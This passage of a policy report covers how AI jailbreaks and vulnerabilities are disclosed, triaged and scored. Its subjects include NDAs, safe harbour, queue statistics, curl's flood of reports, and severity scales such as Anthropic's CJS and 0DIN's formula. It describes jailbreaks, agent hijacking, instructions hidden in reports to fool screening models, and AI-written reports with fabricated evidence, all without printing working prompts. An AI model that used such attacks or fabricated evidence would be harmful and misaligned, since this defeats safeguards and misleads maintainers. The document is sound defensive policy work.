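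In software security, one finder can notify many companies without such an agreement. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the security-research group Disclose.io, describes how the security company Wiz reported one flaw to six makers of AI coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, though it had already added relevant warnings to its product. Two smaller companies were still working on it when Wiz published. Publishing before every company had finished carried some risk, but it let customers see which products had a fix.

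Anthropic's own cyber programme is the best evidence that it could handle jailbreaks in a similar way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about hacking than biology because of pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, rather than because biology is more dangerous. Another possible reason is that software owners can patch a vulnerability that a model has helped to find, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way. The biology bounty also gives participants confidential questions that Anthropic has an interest in protecting. These reasons justify keeping the questions and the model's answers secret for a long time, but they only weakly justify withholding that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

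A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to let the finder warn the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that allow such warnings and also allow reports to governments. The NDAs would let researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or an agreed period has passed. In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of the process.

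Overly strict terms may also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants, who would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One was interested in the subject but called the NDA "a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how many capable researchers stay away, and neither company's programme page gives figures for applicants or submissions.

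### Google's reason for leaving jailbreaks out

Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Such slow fixes make coordinated disclosure difficult, because an embargo may run out before the jailbreak is fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of Amazon's warning, but it addressed one technique and did not guarantee protection against others.

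Google may therefore be right that jailbreaks as a whole are a long-term problem, even though many individual jailbreaks can be fixed quickly. A reporting channel is useful even when the fix is slow, because a company that learns of a universal jailbreak can watch for people using it, restrict risky accounts or delay a launch while its engineers work on the underlying weakness. A thumbs-down on a single answer gives the company very little information to work with.

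### Legal protection for finders

Researchers usually have to break a model's usage policy to test its safeguards, because they must ask for things that the policy forbids. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* adds that terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a company could read these bans broadly enough to cover ordinary research. Some researchers therefore keep their findings to themselves.

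Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published rules for testing. Software companies often make such promises, but the protection is less certain for jailbreaks, because a promise attached to a security programme may not cover findings that the programme excludes. For example, HackerOne's record for Anthropic's old disclosure programme lists it under the platform's standard safe harbour, but the entry for a separate AI safe harbour is blank. The blank entry does not mean that Anthropic refused this protection, but a cautious researcher would want a clear answer before starting.

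A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so the researcher in the example would need one from each of five companies. A company that promises not to sue may still be free to close the researcher's account. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty have less to worry about, since Anthropic authorises their tests and supplies the model. In practice, accepting the NDA is one of the conditions of that permission.

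The law offers researchers little help. The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether access to a computer was authorised, and company safe harbours rely on how courts interpret that word. *Policy Pulse* reported in July that a federal appeals court was considering whether an AI agent breaks the law when it logs in to Amazon with a customer's password against Amazon's wishes. The ruling could affect researchers who use agents in their tests. In Britain, a proposal for a legal defence for security researchers had stalled, and campaigners said the version under discussion would exclude people who hunt for bug bounties.

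Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten AI bills, four of them already law, from seven US states. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a leading model. Connecticut's law comes closest, because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner. Disclose.io also infers that the bills may make research harder indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system.

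### Evidence that finders should not send

For most flaws, more evidence makes a report easier to check. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest exception, because sending it can be a crime, even in a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and credit only the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, with guidance on this in its form. Google's programme refers researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

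FLARE-AI blocks ordinary reports about child sexual abuse material and refers the finder to the authorities. Child-safety experts had recommended sending the evidence to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and giving the developer a stripped-down report naming the model and the type of failure. Some of them wanted to remove free-text boxes from the developer's report, in case a finder's description was itself illegal. Without a description, the developer might have little information to help reproduce the failure.

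Weapons instructions are also risky to pass around. In his report to xAI, Barton-Cooper compromised by redacting the dangerous details and leaving enough to show what kind of help the model had given. A company that needs the full text can ask for it and arrange a secure way to receive it, but this depends on someone there replying to the report.

### When finders publish

A finder who has signed no agreement with the developer still has to decide how long to wait for a fix. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set out its approach in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer before it publishes, but decides case by case whether to give any warning of behavioural flaws.

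A flaw counts as a security vulnerability under the policy only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Ordinary software flaws usually qualify, but only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards do, including universal jailbreaks and those that unlock serious help with hacking or biology. For systems already in public use, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both sides agree to extend the period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

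Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people in mental distress. An embargo on reports of these flaws may do more harm than good. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, publishing the flaw gives attackers very little and could lead users to choose a safer product. Transluce therefore considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public in the meantime.

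The researcher's biology jailbreak would probably count as a security vulnerability, so all five companies could expect a private warning and about 60 days. But Transluce's definition requires that a fix exist. If Google is right that some jailbreaks have no quick fix, the hardest ones to fix would fail that definition, even though the policy names universal jailbreaks as an example of what it covers. A separate exception deals with much of this problem by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when a model's weights are public and nobody can patch it.

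Transluce may also give no advance warning to companies that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer researchers legal protection, but users bear part of the risk if attackers learn of a flaw before the company does. When a developer gives Transluce special access to a model under an NDA, its terms can override the 60-day limit.

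## Checking reports and coping with their number

Suppose the researcher with the biology jailbreak sends it to Anthropic. The analyst gets a description, a few redacted screenshots and perhaps the prompt itself. The researcher may be right, mistaken or lying, and the analyst has to work out which before engineers spend weeks on a new classifier. Every hour spent on this report also delays the others in the queue.

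### Testing a single report

The analyst starts by running the jailbreak on the model version the finder named, with the same safeguards on. This is easier with reports from Anthropic's biology bounty, whose participants already test against the current safeguards. The analyst should also ask the model the same question without the jailbreak. If it still answers, the jailbreak made no difference, and the flaw is that the safeguards don't cover the question.

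Next the analyst measures how often the jailbreak works. If 20 attempts all fail, the analyst can rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence, because a jailbreak that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20). An attacker needs about seven attempts on average to succeed with such a jailbreak, so an analyst who closes the report as "could not reproduce" may be dismissing a serious flaw. As a rule of thumb, if all n attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/n. Sixty failures lower that limit to 5%.

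The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. For example, if the company's monitoring restricts the analyst's test account after the third try, the later failures are not evidence of whether the jailbreak works.

Some programmes set a minimum success rate, such as the 50% that OpenAI requires for reports of planted text that hijacks an AI agent. A minimum saves analysts from investigating flukes, but a short test can't reliably show whether an attack meets it. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding in four or fewer of ten attempts. The minimum also excludes some attacks that matter. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing planted text that works 40% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 400 of them.

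The analyst then varies the wording and the question to find out whether the finder has a general technique or a single prompt that happened to work. The shared question set in Anthropic's bounty also lets the company compare the breadth of one jailbreak with another's. The analyst should hold back some variations to test the engineers' fix, because a filter trained on the reported prompt may block that prompt but miss a paraphrase.

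The analyst tries the technique on other companies' models to learn who else needs a warning. Finally, the analyst estimates the capability gain by comparing the output with what weaker models and ordinary searches provide, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 findings in June.

Trying each of ten variations twenty times on five models produces 1,000 answers. Software can collect them, but someone who knows biology has to judge whether the dangerous ones are correct, and a triage team has few such people.

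### Finding the few severe reports

A team that cannot test every report this thoroughly needs a quick screen to choose which ones to test. Suppose 1% of reports are severe, and the screen catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 are severe and the screen flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flagged reports, or about 16%, are severe, because there are so many ordinary reports that even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

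Such a screen is still useful because it cuts the pile from 10,000 reports to 590. But analysts who keep meeting false alarms may start to skim, and nobody plans to read the rejected reports, which include five severe ones. Running the flagged reports through a second screen of the same accuracy would raise the share that are severe to about 78%, but it would also reject about five more severe reports. That works only if the two screens make different mistakes. Two AI models that both rate well-written reports as more credible would pass many of the same false ones.

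Real screens may also do worse than 95%, because even specialists disagree about severity. In the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of software vulnerabilities, with two working independently on each one. Their CVSS answers were identical for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12%, though a single differing answer counted as disagreement even if the final scores were close. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score. The inspectors also tried an AI model, which was about as inconsistent as the specialists.

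### How a queue gets out of hand

A correct decision can still come too late. Suppose that, on average, *n* reports arrive each day and one analyst can close 10. In the simplest queueing model, a report waits an average of *n* ÷ (10 × (10 − *n*)) days before the analyst starts on it.

| Reports arriving per day | Average wait in days | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8 |
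| 9.5 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 98 |

An increase of 19%, from 8 reports a day to 9.5, makes the wait almost five times as long. At 8 a day, the analyst has room for two extra reports and can soon work off the backlog from a bad morning. At 9.5, the analyst has room for only half a report, so each bad morning delays everyone for days.

The model assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary at random (most short, a few very long), and that a single analyst takes reports in order of arrival. It also assumes that no finder withdraws a report and that the queue has had time to settle. Real queues break several of these assumptions. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum on AI described reports arriving in waves, with some senders delivering hundreds of issues at once. Such waves make waits longer than the model predicts. Several analysts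 sharing one queue would shorten them. If more than 10 reports a day keep arriving, the queue grows without limit and the model gives no average wait.

Taking urgent reports first greatly shortens their wait. If 9.5 reports arrive a day and one in ten is urgent, the urgent ones wait about 0.1 days and the rest about 2.1. But the team has to recognise urgent reports on arrival, and any severe report it misses will wait with the rest.

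### Software triage in 2026

The National Vulnerability Database built up a large backlog because entries kept arriving faster than its analysts could process them. The backlog began in February 2024, when the analysts' contract lapsed and their work almost stopped; AI did not start it. NIST hired a new team and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month. NIST never managed more than 5,000, and could have reached only about 5,300 with every analyst fully trained and doing nothing else. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

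NIST said it prioritized entries for vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, but it had set no deadline for them. The inspectors chose one weekday as a reasonable limit and found that NIST had missed it for 34% of the 226 such entries they checked.

In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. On 15 April, NIST stopped analysing every entry. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists the three groups it prioritises instead: vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software, such as programs that run with high privileges. NIST aims to process the known-exploited ones within one business day. It also moved unprocessed entries published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the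 submitter has supplied one.

This is a sensible response to a queue that had no prospect of clearing, and it gives the most urgent entries a deadline, which they had lacked. But two of the three groups depend on what the software does or who uses it, not on how severe the flaw is, so a severe flaw in a specialised product that no federal agency uses could remain unanalysed. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities and invites users to request an analysis by email, but this helps only if someone has already noticed that the entry matters.

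Other organisations are under similar pressure. In August, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that its vulnerability response team had 360 to 400 cases open at a time, clearly more than a year earlier (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). GitHub, which hosts software projects and can assign CVE identifiers, had published more than 7,000 of these identifiers so far in 2026. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed this was a record for any organisation in the CVE programme.

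These figures measure workload, which can rise without any increase in danger. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that a longer CVE list may mean only that more people are finding and recording vulnerabilities. His colleague Ben Edwards found signs of recent growth in the publication data but warned against relying on anecdotes.

Some participants at the forum said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and described large backlogs and burnout. A few had noticed no meaningful change. More than 700 people had registered for the meeting, which was about AI and vulnerability discovery. Those under the most strain had the most reason to attend, so their answers probably overstate the typical increase. The answers are better evidence of where the delays are. Participants said the main bottleneck was now checking and ranking reports and removing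 duplicates. Ken Williams of Broadcom said companies sometimes find a vulnerability themselves and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later.

### How many of the reports are right

Ficorilli said that inaccurate AI-written reports, often called "AI slop", flooded software maintainers in the first four months of 2026. Since then AI models have produced mostly valid reports, but the wrong ones have become so convincing that a maintainer may find it quicker to fix a reported flaw than to prove it isn't real. An AI company can rarely fix a reported jailbreak without checking it first, because a new filter also blocks harmless requests.

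The open-source project curl has published unusually full records of this change. Its software transfers data over the internet, runs on phones, cars and televisions, and has perhaps 30 billion installations. At one time its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. From about March 2026 the reports became much better and much more numerous. By the time Stenberg wrote the post *The pressure*, the team was receiving more than one a day, double the 2025 rate, and he was spending almost all his working time on them.

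Curl may be an extreme case. In January Stenberg cited HackerOne figures showing that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year, while curl's had risen sharply.

On 5 November curl received the results of a scan it had requested from Anthropic, whose OSS Scanner uses AI to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. The results listed 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability,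 which partly explains why the maintainers confirmed so few.

In Anthropic's wider search of open-source software, Claude had produced 37,966 "candidates" by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and judged 94% valid, according to Anthropic (2026). That is close to the result for curl, whose maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, pointed to a real problem, although they did not think most of those problems affected security. If the firms started with the most promising candidates, the rest will contain more errors.

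Repairs lag far behind discovery. Maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 Anthropic findings they had received. Some of the reports were recent, so that share will probably rise. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the findings directly, and it warns that these may include false positives. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it aims to send no more than maintainers can absorb, but curl's 45 findings arrived in a single email. Stenberg entered them into the project's tracker over several days to avoid overloading the team.

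### What each remedy would miss

Requiring proof with every report moves work from the recipient to the finder. Under its bounty rules on HackerOne, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (daniel.haxx.se) and accompanying posts, Stenberg asks finders for a script that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the team has to write one. Requiring a script removes many false reports but few trivial ones. The scanner's 45 findings came with such scripts, and only five were vulnerabilities. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the July forum that some AI-written reports contain fabricated evidence, so someone still has to run the proof.

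Requiring full proof for reports about AI systems would exclude some of the most important ones. Someone whose brother received dangerous advice from a chatbot during a mental health crisis may have only one screenshot and no way to repeat the conversation. If a jailbreak makes a model give instructions for building weapons, full proof is itself dangerous to send. A company could require full proof before paying a reward but still read reports that lack it.

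A finder's reputation is an easy way to decide which reports to open first, but most people who report to curl have never done so before, and many use pseudonyms. HackerOne's reputation system did not keep the bad reports out. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg also tried making finders declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day.

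A source's good record can also mislead. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the same OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Ranking reports by source would then have put November's batch of 45 first in the queue, though it contained nothing above low severity.

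Some people have urged curl to charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg has declined so far, because international payments and refund disputes would create more work and a fee would keep out some finders with real vulnerabilities. A fee can also deter volunteers while careless senders keep reporting in the hope of a bounty. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and one in 20 of a careless sender's reports earns it. Each report is worth $50 on average, so the sender still profits after paying a $20 fee, while a finder who wants no reward loses $20. A deposit that the company returns for valid reports would be fairer, but someone would have to define "valid". Under a strict definition, the finder of the 36 ordinary bugs would have lost 36 deposits for reporting real problems.

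Curl instead ended its bounty on 31 January, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The number of reports fell substantially at first, then rose above its old level even though the project still paid nothing. The effect is hard to isolate, because curl also left HackerOne and returned on 1 March, at about the time the better AI-written reports began. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who invented flaws for money, but it did not prevent the later surge of mostly competent reports.

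Automated screening is the only one of these remedies that can easily scale with the number of reports. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the claimed severity against the project's own policies, and writes a summary for a human to confirm. Checking for invented files is easy to automate and the results are hard to dispute, but automated severity assessments are less reliable. Galinkin found that models give more useful assessments when they answer each CVSS question against set criteria than when they produce a score directly, but that they can still misclassify reports or fail without warning.

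Attackers can also manipulate a model that reads reports. A sender could hide an instruction in a report to mark it as critical, or flood the queue with reports written to look convincing. A screen trained on past reports may also rank a new kind of attack low because it resembles nothing severe in the record. One safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the rejected reports. If they read 300 and find none that are severe, probably less than 1% of the rejected reports are severe. The screen in the earlier example rejects 9,410 reports, so it could still have missed up to 94 severe ones.

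Several organisations are going ahead with automation. The *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September talk on AI agents that help analyse entries in NIST's database. HackerOne (2026) said in July that it would test how well Claude Mythos 5 can confirm that a vulnerability is exploitable and help rank findings. Both uses are easier to check than a model's overall opinion of a report, since people can test whether an exploit runs.

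Ranking vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation removes the most work. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence told the July forum that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue gives defenders a short list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so they can fix those first.

But a vulnerability enters that catalogue only after someone has exploited it, as the security company Rapid7 points out in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026). Another common tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, tries to predict exploitation, but it learns from past attacks, and attackers with AI may behave differently. Rapid7 adds that these attackers can combine several minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, which a ranking of single vulnerabilities may not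 reveal. Rapid7 sells vulnerability management products, so it gains from doubts about free public lists, but the delay it describes is real.

Evidence that people are exploiting a jailbreak is mostly in the developer's own usage records, and there may be no records if the model's weights are public. Someone who obtains instructions for a pathogen may leave no other sign until they use the pathogen. Proof of misuse should therefore move a report to the front of the queue, but a lack of proof is a poor reason to move one back.

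## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A triage team often has to rank a jailbreak before anyone knows whether attackers have used it, so it has to estimate how much harm the jailbreak could do. It cannot treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because companies will keep receiving reports of new ones. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed over Fable 5 that month, they had no common scale for comparing their views. Anthropic published a draft of one in early July.

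### Why CVSS fits jailbreaks poorly

CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities, measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a nerve agent steals none of the company's data, alters none of its files and leaves the service running. An analyst could honestly rate every impact as "none", which would produce a score of 0.0 however easy the attack was.

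CVSS 4.0 also lets analysts count damage to other systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with hacking could score close to 10 if the analyst includes every computer that an attacker might later break into with that help. The score then depends mostly on how far ahead the analyst looks. Prompt injection is easier to score, because an attack like the one on GitLab exposes data in a particular system that the analyst can identify.

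CVSS also assumes that a flaw's basic severity stays the same. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* defines its Base metrics as qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, and puts changing factors into separate groups. But a jailbreak's severity depends on what else the attacker could use, which can change whenever a company releases a model.

CVSS is a poor guide to what to fix first, even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with the SSVC decision tree, and it expects any jailbreak scale to lack context in the same way. Its example is a technique that works both on a customer-service chatbot and on a model with control of a company's production systems. A score for the technique alone would hide the very different risks. This objection is strong when the attacker wants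 to hijack somebody else's system, but it matters less when the attacker wants the model's help, because they can choose where to use the technique and will pick the most capable model available.

### How Anthropic's scale works

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Many of these rate as minor because Fable 5's filters deliberately block more than they need to. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups.

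| Group | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
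| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; security training | Allow |

Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only low-risk requests, because it has crossed the safety margin without reaching anything the company badly wants to protect. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this category. It considers most jailbreaks that unlock one specific harmful behaviour to be of low to moderate severity, and universal jailbreaks to be the most serious.

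To place a jailbreak on the CJS scale, a grader scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
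| Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. For example, a jailbreak that takes an experienced prompter a week to get working, but then gives a professional hacker help that no other tool offers, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only two of the 20 exploits a model produces work, and only an expert can tell which two, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

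The grader scores capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If it is zero, the grader classes the jailbreak as CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and uses a table to convert the sum into a level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak would then be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five.

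*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials contain the same thing.

The rule about zero saves analysts from spending time on jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably have scored zero too, given Anthropic's retest results. But once a technique gets a zero, nobody scores its breadth. Before recording a zero, a grader should try the technique on hard problems, as Mowshowitz proposed for Fable 5.

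The level that comes from the sum is a minimum. Graders may use their judgement to raise it but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The model has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The company has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
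- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another flaw that is still open.

This rule stops a company from calculating "high" and then lowering the level to "medium". But a company that wants a lower level can still give a lower score on one of the axes. The rule also lets careful graders correct levels that were calculated too low but not those calculated too high, so engineers may build filters that block harmless requests for little benefit.

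A severity level is useful only if it leads to action. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the most severe level, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It has set no timetable for the lower levels, where most reports are likely to fall.

### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three imaginary jailbreaks, each of which gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. Log4Shell became public in December 2021.

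Two of the scenarios take place in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at that time. An attacker with the jailbreak would have had a way into systems around the world that nobody knew to defend, so these two receive the more severe ratings. Graders also need the power to raise a level, because a technique that finds only Log4Shell scores zero for breadth even though that one vulnerability would justify an urgent response.

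In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, and it does the same thing as before. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds nothing to what the attacker could already do. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

This is the right result for triage, since a company has little reason to interrupt its engineers over something a free scanner can do. But it means every CJS level needs a date, and someone has to reassess old levels. It also rewards delay, because a jailbreak's severity may fall if a company leaves it open for six months while other companies' models catch up.

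### Other ways to measure a jailbreak

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes a few days before Anthropic's draft came out:

- Universality runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one field, to several fields.
- Depth runs from one exchange, through a longer conversation, to a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks measures how dangerous the output is, from mild or already available material to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
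- Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Hayum doesn't combine the four into a total. The resulting profile contains more information than a single level but doesn't show which of two jailbreaks to handle first.

Mozilla runs a bug bounty for AI models called 0DIN, which does use a single number. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the formula:

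Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargetability + 0.3 × output fidelity)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A technique scores 1 for vendors if it works on models from five companies, and 1 for models if it works on 31 models. Retargetability is how well the technique transfers to other forbidden subjects, and output fidelity is how fully the answers provide what the attacker asked for.

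A perfect jailbreak that works on only one model can therefore score no more than about 6.5. One that works on ten models from five companies can reach 9.0, even if all ten are old models repeating textbook material, because the formula has no term for capability gain. Under CJS, the jailbreak that yields textbook material could score CJS-0 and the single-model jailbreak much higher. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn than how urgently to act.

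*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a technique that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or biology. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines components of known jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses this toolkit.

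| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking alone; $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The two higher figures apply only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and it held some attacks back. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. $14,000 is still a small sum for a government or a criminal gang.

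These figures describe a model's safeguards, so a grader can't use them to rank two reports about the same model, but they can help the grader judge discoverability. If an automated search finds a similar jailbreak for $24, others have probably found the reported one too, even if the company believes that finding it took rare skill. The estimate stops being relevant once someone publishes a working prompt, since the next attacker pays nothing to find it.

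In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed another scale, a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the CJS axes. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers flaws other than jailbreaks, such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber argues that the industry should settle on AIVSS, and warns that otherwise security teams will have to translate between incompatible scales. Its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, but the warning is reasonable, because a coordinator would find it difficult to rank a jailbreak that is "high" on one company's scale and 6.5 on another's.

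### One finding on two scales

Suppose a team of researchers finds a technique that gets a model to break into corporate networks. The technique works on many kinds of hacking tasks but nothing else. The model can work for hours as an agent, and it finds vulnerabilities that no other public model can. The technique requires expert prompting and many retries, and the researchers have told only the developer.

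| Fact about the finding | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| The output speeds up expert hackers and could do severe harm | Capability gain: 4, the maximum | Unlocks: top step |
| It works on many hacking tasks, but only on hacking | Breadth: high | Universality: middle step |
| It works throughout long agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth: top step |
| It needs skilled prompting and many retries | Ease of weaponization: low | No separate axis |
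| One team knows it and has reported it in confidence | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: bottom step |

The two scales agree on the most important fact, how much the jailbreak unlocks. They differ on the model's ability to work alone for hours. This puts the jailbreak on the top step for depth in Hayum's proposal, but counts only indirectly in CJS, for instance if it lets the technique cover more of the steps in an attack. CJS gives separate weight to the skilled prompting, which Hayum's axes reflect only in the small number of people who could reproduce the technique.

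Secrecy also affects CJS and Hayum's profile differently. Under CJS, the zero for discoverability and the low score for ease of weaponization lower the sum, so the jailbreak may get a lower level than its capability gain suggests. Hayum's profile lists the low diffusion score separately, so it doesn't offset the two top scores. Unlike a single level, the profile can let a manager conclude both that the jailbreak needs senior attention and that engineers probably have some time to build a good fix.

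If someone leaks a ready-made prompt the next day, discoverability and diffusion both jump to the maximum, and ease of weaponization also rises if the prompt works at once. The triage team then has to rescore the jailbreak that day. The CJS sum can also fall if a finder agrees to keep a technique confidential, even though nobody has fixed anything. The lower score makes sense as an estimate of the immediate risk, but another finder may already have the same technique and tell nobody.

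### Problems with adding the scores

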